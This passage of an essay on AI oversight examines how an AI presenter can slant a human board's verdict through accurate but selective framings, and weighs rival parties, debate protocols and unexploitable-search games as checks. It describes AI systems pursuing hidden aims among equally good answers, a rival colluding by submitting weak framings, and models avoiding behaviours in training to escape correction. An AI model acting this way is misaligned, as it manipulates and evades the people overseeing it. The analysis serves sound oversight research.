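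The one real gap in this arrangement is that the ratings don't show how much the wording matters. If one member gives 60 and another gives 40, nobody can tell whether the difference comes from the framings or from the members. To find out, the organisation has to run an occasional factorial test with outside readers, and one test can cover a whole class of requests.

Writing the framings also takes time. If a careful writer needs a day to write four accurate framings, eight independent ones take two days, far longer than the 40 minutes the board spends reading them. Language models that have no part in the proposal could draft the framings, leaving people to run the derivability test.

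The organisation can save the longer procedures for close cases. If the standard deviation of the lean was 1.8 in earlier tests, the 95 percent margin around an average of eight ratings is about 3.5 points. A request needs more ratings only if its average falls between about 46.5 and 53.5, so one that averages 30 or 70 needs none. The extra ratings should come from people who haven't yet read any version of the request.

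## Opposing framings from a second party, and what to do when the verdict moves

A lottery relies on luck to find a framing that would change the board's verdict. An organisation can instead reward a second party, human or AI, for producing an equivalent framing that changes the verdict.

Suppose the presenter has shown the flood-gate board its best four framings out of 100, rated 57.5, 55.7, 54.7 and 54.0. The second party, or rival, might answer with this one:

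"The automated system's failures are harder to reverse. Under that system, the city floods in 8 of 100 severe storms, 8 more than with a perfect record. Under present operation, it floods in 15."

All three facts are there, so the framing passes the derivability test. If the rival predicts ratings as well as the presenter does and picks the framing with the lowest predicted rating from the same 100, the expected rating is 32.5. The board would approve the request under any of the presenter's framings and refuse it under the rival's.

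### When competition informs a judge

Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, examined the common belief that a judge will learn everything relevant if interested parties compete to persuade her with verifiable information. They found that a judge who reasons strategically, and knows which facts matter and what the parties want, may not need competition. If she lacks that skill or knowledge, competition is not always enough, but it can make up for what she lacks when the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed or when she is trying to advance the parties' own welfare. In other settings she needs both competition and a sophisticated scepticism.

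The flood-gate board falls short of the ideal judge because it doesn't know what the presenter left out, so it has to rely on parties with opposed interests. A second AI system that also gains from approval wouldn't help. *Competition in Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2011) restates the condition for full disclosure, which is that at least one party must want the truth known, whatever it is.

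They also show that competition can suppress information. In their example, two companies each sell a drug that has a 20 percent chance of working well for each customer. Half the customers always buy whichever drug looks better. The other half buy the better drug only if its chance of working well for them is above 50 percent. Each company can reveal whether its drug works well for each customer, or stay silent.

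| | Company 2 silent | Company 2 reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Company 1 silent | 25% of customers each | Company 1 gets 40%, company 2 gets 20% |
| Company 1 reveals | Company 1 gets 20%, company 2 gets 40% | 34% each |

Each company does better by staying silent, whatever the other does, so customers learn nothing. If the companies colluded to maximise their joint sales, both would publish their results. But if each company could also publish results about the other's drug, each would do so, and customers would learn everything. Gentzkow and Kamenica prove more generally that competition is guaranteed to reveal no less than collusion, whatever the parties want, only if each party alone can supply as much information as all of them together.

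For the flood gates, this suggests that the rival should be free to redescribe the whole request. If the organisation asked the presenter to describe the benefits and the rival to describe the risks, the rival couldn't answer a flattering comparison point with a less flattering one. The number of framings matters too, because Gentzkow and Kamenica assume that no party can drown out another with useless messages. That assumption would fail if the presenter had forty places on the board's reading list and the rival had one.

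Both papers are about facts, though, and the flood-gate fact sheet has already disclosed those. How far the board's rating depends on the wording is still hidden. Two parties with opposite aims will reveal roughly how high and how low the rating can go, but not the pool average.

In the pool of 100, the presenter's top four framings average 55.5 and the rival's bottom four average 34.5, so the eight together average 45. This matches the pool average because the two are equally skilled and the pool is symmetrical. If the presenter's predictions correlate at 0.8 with the true shifts and the rival's at only 0.5, the eight average about 46.6. A lopsided pool moves the average further. If the pool has the long upper tail of an exponential distribution, the top four framings average about 15.5 points above the pool average and the bottom four only about 4.9 below it. The eight then average 50.3,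 and the board approves a request whose pool average is 45, even though both sides had equal space and equal skill.

### Experiments with opposed framings

In 2004 the political scientists Paul Sniderman and Sean Theriault argued from survey experiments that most framing studies exaggerate the power of framing, because they show each person only one side. When their respondents were given both sides' framings together, they tended to take the position that fitted their existing values.

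Dennis Chong and James Druckman reached a less comforting result in 2007, when they tested adults and students on two issues, the management of urban growth and an extremist group's right to hold a rally. They varied whether people saw a single framing, several on one side or framings on opposite sides, and distinguished strong framings from weak ones. A framing's strength mattered more than how often people saw it, and opposing framings changed the effect of framing without eliminating it. An organisation therefore can't assume that an opposing framing will cancel the presenter's.

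These experiments used emphasis framings, in which each side raises a different consideration, such as free speech or public safety. Someone who reads both sides therefore has more considerations to weigh. But a board member who reads "dry in 92" and then "floods in 8" learns nothing new about the gates. She may notice that the two framings are equivalent and settle on a considered view, or she may just repeat her first rating, as many of LeBoeuf and Shafir's students seem to have done.

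### Letting the opponent overrule the judge

The best-known way to give an AI system a rival is debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018. Two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a judge, usually a person. The method works only if true arguments are systematically more persuasive to the judge than false ones, and consistent human errors could remove that advantage.

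Irving suggested a partial remedy in a 2025 post for UK AISI, the AI Security Institute. One debater, Alice, argues that a statement is true, and the other, Bob, tries to refute her. At certain points the debate depends on a person's answer to some smaller question. Bob chooses a rule R that marks some of these possible questions, and whenever the debate reaches a marked one, he can replace the person's answer with anything he likes. The rule can mark only a small share of questions:

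Pr(R(x) = 1) ≤ ε, for questions x drawn from a distribution μ.

Bob represents human errors that nobody knows how to locate. If he and Alice had unlimited computing power, Alice could win only with an argument that would survive no matter which fraction ε of the answers were wrong. An argument that depends on one answer fails because Bob will mark that question, but one that reaches its conclusion in many separate ways may survive.

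The distribution μ could be a natural one, such as the questions people normally face, or the induced one, meaning the questions that trained debaters put to the judge. The choice matters a great deal because even if people answer 99 percent of ordinary questions correctly, debaters might steer towards strange questions that nearly all fall within the other 1 percent, and the judge would then be wrong almost every time. Developers can observe the induced distribution by watching the debaters, but they may not know the natural one. In both cases, it is still an assumption that people are wrong on at most a fraction ε of the questions.

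Wei Dai, a cryptographer who writes about AI alignment, asked in the comments how anyone could set ε by experiment when many important questions have no known answers to check against. The reply gave two options. Sometimes a larger, more expert team can spend longer on a sample of questions, and its answers can serve as the standard. Otherwise, developers could raise ε until the system stops making progress on useful work, then lower it a little. By the reply's own account, that second method sets ε by competitiveness rather than safety.

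A further comment pointed out that Bob may have too much power even when ε is tiny. For example, the human could be replaced with a source that knows whether any given computer program will eventually stop. If the debate is about one program, and Alice can't prove the answer herself, Bob can mark every question that bears on it. Those questions are a tiny fraction of the questions about all programs, so Alice loses even though the source never makes a mistake. This assumes that Bob chooses his rule after seeing the topic of the debate.

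The protocol was not designed for framings, but both difficulties have close parallels in the flood-gate case. The natural distribution corresponds to the pool of 100 framings, and the induced distribution corresponds to the four the presenter shows. The board would refuse the request under about 84 of the 100, and the presenter takes all four from the rest.

Now suppose the rival may overrule the board's ratings on 5 percent of framings. If the organisation measures that share over the pool, the rival can overrule five ratings, enough to veto all four framings the board has seen. If it measures the share over the framings shown, 5 percent of four is less than one, so the rival can't overrule any. The two measures agree only if the framings shown represent the pool, as they would after a fair lottery.

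If the board could rate all 100, the rule would act as a safety margin. The rival would replace the five highest ratings with zeros, so a request would need a pool average of about 53.2 to still average 50 afterward. If the rival could replace 10 percent of the ratings, the request would need about 56.5. Wei Dai's question would then be how large to make that margin, and the board could not work that out from the ratings.

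### Hidden aims among equally good answers

A presenter that chooses between accurate framings has a freedom that AI systems also have in many other tasks. In *Unexploitable search* (2025), Jacob Pfau and Geoffrey Irving consider tasks with many good answers, such as writing code or advising on research. A system could choose among equally high-scoring answers to serve a hidden aim. For example, it might write working code that is slightly easier to attack later. No single answer would need to look bad, and the harm could build up over many requests.

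Pfau and Irving object that a system trained to choose randomly among good answers can add the randomness where it does no good, for example by varying the variable names in its code. The same can happen with framings. In the pool with five two-version dimensions, a fully random choice has five bits of randomness. A presenter that randomises only order, names and typography supplies three of those bits, or 60 percent, and its framings still lean by 7 points on average.

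They propose a game to direct the randomness towards choices that matter:

1. Bob secretly chooses a test that labels some possible answers "evil".
2. Alice, who hasn't seen the test, gives an answer.
3. If the test doesn't label her answer evil, Alice wins.
4. If it does, Bob wins only if he can produce an answer that scores about as well and isn't labelled evil.

Alice can't know which property Bob will pick, so she does best to avoid any pattern that he could have avoided without lowering the score. The analysis assumes symmetry, meaning that every bad answer has a good one near it with a similar score. This would hold if bad answers were good answers with a subtle flaw that could be removed without lowering the score much. If Alice has unlimited computing power and answers either pass or fail, her best strategy is to choose among all the passing answers with equal probability. Under the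 symmetry assumption, at least half of her answers are then harmless.

Pfau and Irving acknowledge that ideal random training would give the same result. They hope the game will be easier to use in practice because the organisation can restrict Bob to tests that a short prompt can describe. No short prompt describes an arbitrary renaming of variables, so Bob wouldn't waste effort on it.

This advantage probably doesn't carry over fully to framings. "Calls it System A" is as short a description as "counts dry storms", so Bob could use either as his test. The organisation would still need to know which dimensions affect the board's verdict and restrict him to those. Symmetry is also only partly plausible. "Dry in 92" has an obvious counterpart in "floods in 8", but an unusually persuasive sentence may have no equally persuasive opposite, as in the pool with a long upper tail.

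One critic in the comments thought the proposal was heading in the wrong direction because, if Bob can use a test for bad answers, he can also use its opposite to label good answers evil. A system that would have behaved well every time would then have a reason to behave badly half the time. The respondent answered that harmful properties differ from their opposites because it is hard for an answer to have many harmful properties at once without looking bad. The respondent also separated three goals: preventing a system from always giving the same kind of answer, preventing its choices from serving one hidden aim across many tasks, and making every single answer safe. The third would require very strong assumptions, which the respondent doubted would hold for hidden flaws in code.

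The objection seems weaker for framings than for code. A flaw in half of a system's programs can still cause a disaster. But if one framing raises the board's rating by 5 points and another lowers it by 5, the two effects cancel out in the average, so an even mixture is close to what the organisation wants.

The same critic preferred to train the system to stay close to what a person would have written, because exploitation is likely to look unusual by human standards. The reply was that this suits advanced research poorly, since it limits the system to human ability and requires a continuing supply of human work. Describing three facts about flood gates is much easier than advanced research, and people already do it well. A presenter that stayed close to independent human writers would inherit their habits but have little room to add its own slant.

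### A judge who has already heard one side

A rival's framing can correct the presenter's only if the board gives it a fair reading. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, tested whether people who have seen an AI system's answer can still judge it well. They gave 106 freelancers in the UK 48 questions each, with two possible answers per question, on contract law, evidence law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban. Participants gave a probability for each answer, read the response of GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, and gave their probabilities again. They then researched the question online for about 20 minutes and gave a final judgement. Participants knew that the AI was usually but not always right. It was right on 75 percent of the questions.

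Half the participants also received research suggestions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. This group got 73 percent of the questions right in the end, and the other group got 74 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Neither group did better than someone would have by accepting every answer from the AI.

After the research, both groups were more confident in the AI's answer, even when it was wrong, though their confidence rose less then than when it was right. Judging from the participants' notes, one reason may be that many took the failure to find contrary evidence as support for the AI. That inference is weak if the search was unlikely to find such evidence. For the 12 questions that GPT-4 got wrong, experts judged that only 39 percent of its suggestions would probably lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

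An experiment in the extended version of the paper, *Confirmation bias* (2025), is closer to the case where a board also hears from a rival. In it, 192 participants each answered four questions after a free-form conversation with GPT-3.5. Half of them first read AI-written arguments for both answers.

| | Read arguments for both answers | Did not |
|---|---|---|
| Final accuracy (the AI alone scored 75%) | 73% | 69% |
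| Movement towards the AI's answer, for someone who began at 50% | To about 75% | To about 83% |
| Error in stated probabilities (Brier score, lower is better) | 0.376 | 0.329 |

Reading both sides made people rely less on the AI. They were more accurate when it was wrong, though the researchers hadn't planned that analysis. Their overall accuracy didn't improve detectably more, and their stated probabilities were worse. A rival could have the same mixed effect on the flood-gate board, protecting it from a slanted presenter while making it doubt a fair one.

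The experiments used simple procedures and older models, and Recchia and colleagues stress that the results are weak evidence about debates with several rounds. Their questions also had right answers, whereas a rating of the flood-gate request depends partly on values. But Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test with human judges in which an oversight method had beaten simply showing the judge an answer that a frontier model had chosen for itself. In earlier studies where debate did better than a single AI adviser, the adviser had to argue for the wrong answer half the time, so trusting it was a poor strategy.

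The danger for the flood-gate board is reading the presenter's framings first. Suppose members settle on 55.5 after reading them, then move only a fifth of the way towards the 32.5 that fresh readers would give the rival's framing. Their rating is then 50.9, and the request still passes. The organisation should therefore give the rival's framing to people who haven't read the presenter's, without telling them who wrote it. This doesn't remove a general belief that the system is competent. Recchia and colleagues warn that judges may be influenced by the answer they expect from an AI even if they never see that answer.

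### A rival that misses the problem, or hides it

A rival built on the same language model as the presenter may have the same blind spots. Suppose neither notices that the comparison point matters, and both measure results from present operation. In the five-dimension pool, the presenter's framings then get ratings near 52 and the rival's near 44. Their average is 48, but the pool average is 45. The two appear to disagree strongly about the outcome wording, while nobody examines the comparison point they share. Adding a third copy of the model would leave the average just as wrong, for the same reason that correlated framings add little evidence.

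Collusion is worse, because the rival might know of a damaging framing and submit a weak one instead. Pfau and Irving raise this possibility for their own game. If Alice and Bob share a misaligned goal, they could avoid trying certain behaviours during training, so that training never rewards or corrects them. Two AI systems might not need to communicate to do this, because if both were copies of the same model with the same aim, each could work out what the other would do.

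An organisation can test for both failures by planting cases. It gives the rival an old request with a slanted set of framings, for which outside readers have already found an equivalent framing that reverses the verdict, and checks whether the rival finds one too. A rival that regularly misses such framings is either not good enough or not trying, so its failure to find one for a real request is poor evidence that the verdict is stable. Using a rival from another developer, or a person who opposes the request, reduces the risk of collusion but doesn't rule out shared blind spots, since different models learn from much of the same text.

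### A rival that unsettles everything

A capable and hard-working rival creates the opposite problem. With 100 framings and a standard deviation of 5 points, the most favourable framing is about 12.5 points above the pool average and the least favourable about 12.5 below. For any request with a pool average between 37.5 and 62.5, we should therefore expect the board to approve it under at least one framing and refuse it under another.

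If requests have averages spread evenly between 30 and 60, as in an earlier example, the rival and the presenter could produce contradictory verdicts on about 75 percent of them, or about 87 percent with 1,000 framings. If the board received three requests a week, it would face more than two disputed verdicts in that time, many of them on requests that it clearly favours or opposes on average.

The organisation can learn little from a reversed verdict unless it knows how many framings the rival tried. If the first framing from an independent writer reverses the verdict, that suggests the verdict is fragile. But a rival who can pick the most effective of a thousand drafts would probably reverse it anyway, unless wording has little effect on the board. If the standard deviation were 1 point, for example, the rival and presenter could produce contradictory verdicts on only about 17 percent of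 requests, even with 100 framings.

### Rules for a verdict that moves

Once the rival has moved the verdict, the organisation has to decide how to handle the conflicting ratings. The flood-gate request has a pool average of 45, and a request that the board favours has a pool average of 58. Both pools contain 100 framings, with a standard deviation of 5 points. For each request, the presenter shows the four highest-rated framings and the rival shows the lowest-rated one. The ratings are 57.5, 55.7, 54.7, 54.0 and 32.5 for the flood gates, and 70.5, 68.7, 67.7, 67.0 and 45.5 for the favoured request.

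| Rule | Flood-gate request | Favoured request | Who gains power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse if the spread is above 5 | Refused | Refused | The rival gets a veto |
| Escalate if the spread is above 5 | Hearing | Hearing | Either side can force a delay |
| Average the five ratings | Approved, at 50.9 | Approved, at 63.9 | Whoever has more places in the set |
| Average over the reference distribution | Refused, at 45 | Approved, at 58 | Whoever sets the weights |
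| Approve only if the worst framing reaches 50 | Refused, at 32.5 | Refused, at 45.5 | The rival gets a veto |

The crudest of these rules is to refuse every request with a wide spread. It would reject a request rated 70 under one framing and 60 under another, although the board approves it under both. A sensible refinement is to count the verdict as moved only when the ratings fall on both sides of 50. That rule would still have refused the favoured request, because the rival lowered its rating to 45.5.

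Escalation favours whoever gains from delay, even though it gives nobody a formal veto. If a storm season is about to start, a hearing in three months amounts to a refusal for that season. The presenter can also force a hearing by adding a confusing framing when it expects a refusal. The people at the hearing will need a description of the request too, so escalation may only move the framing problem to the hearing.

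Requiring a request to pass under its worst framing works like the economists' rules that demand the same choice under every frame, but defaults to refusal when framings disagree. The pool average a request needs then rises with the number of framings the rival tries, from about 62.5 to pass under the worst of 100 to about 66.2 under the worst of 1,000. For a board with a standard deviation of 1 point, an average of 52.5 is enough to pass under the worst of 100.

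A high bar makes sense when a wrong approval would do far more damage than a wrong refusal, especially if nobody could undo it. But refusal can also do harm. On the flood-gate figures, keeping the present arrangement means about 7 more floods in every 100 severe storms. The rule's effect also depends on which option the organisation treats as the default. If the automated system already operated the gates and the board were deciding whether to bring back human confirmation, the same rule would protect the automated system from change. A presenter that can choose the default therefore gains the veto that the rule was meant to give its opponent.

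Averaging over the reference distribution is the only rule in the table that separates the two requests correctly, if "correctly" means in agreement with the pool average. Neither side can change the result by finding an extreme framing. But the organisation has to estimate the average from a random sample, and the rule doesn't account for how much the verdict varies across framings. A board with an average of 58 might still refuse under a few framings that its members would, on reflection, consider the most honest.

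The organisation could combine the rules by letting the rival trigger a measurement without deciding the outcome. If the rival's framing puts the verdict on the other side of 50, fresh readers rate the request under eight random framings by independent writers, and the rival's own framing doesn't count towards the average. With eight ratings and a sample standard deviation of 5, an average of 45 is enough to refuse the flood-gate request, as before. An average of 58 gives a 95 percent interval of 53.8 to 62.2, so the favoured request passes.

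The organisation should base the rival's reward on the same measurement. Rewarding it for every reversal encourages it to search for highly unusual framings. If the organisation rewards it only when the random sample contradicts the presenter's result, the rival earns a reward on the flood-gate request, where the presenter's framings averaged 55.5, and none on the favoured request. This gives it a reason to challenge slanted sets of framings and leave sound verdicts alone. The rewards and penalties still need to be set with care, since a rival penalised for every failed challenge may stop making challenges.

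Some requests will stay undecided under any practical version of this method. If the pool average is 51 and the standard deviation is 5, about 100 random framings are needed to put the whole interval above 50. The flood-gate organisation could refuse such a request, or ask the board to approve a narrower one, such as letting the system act alone for one storm season, and only when no operator answers within five minutes.
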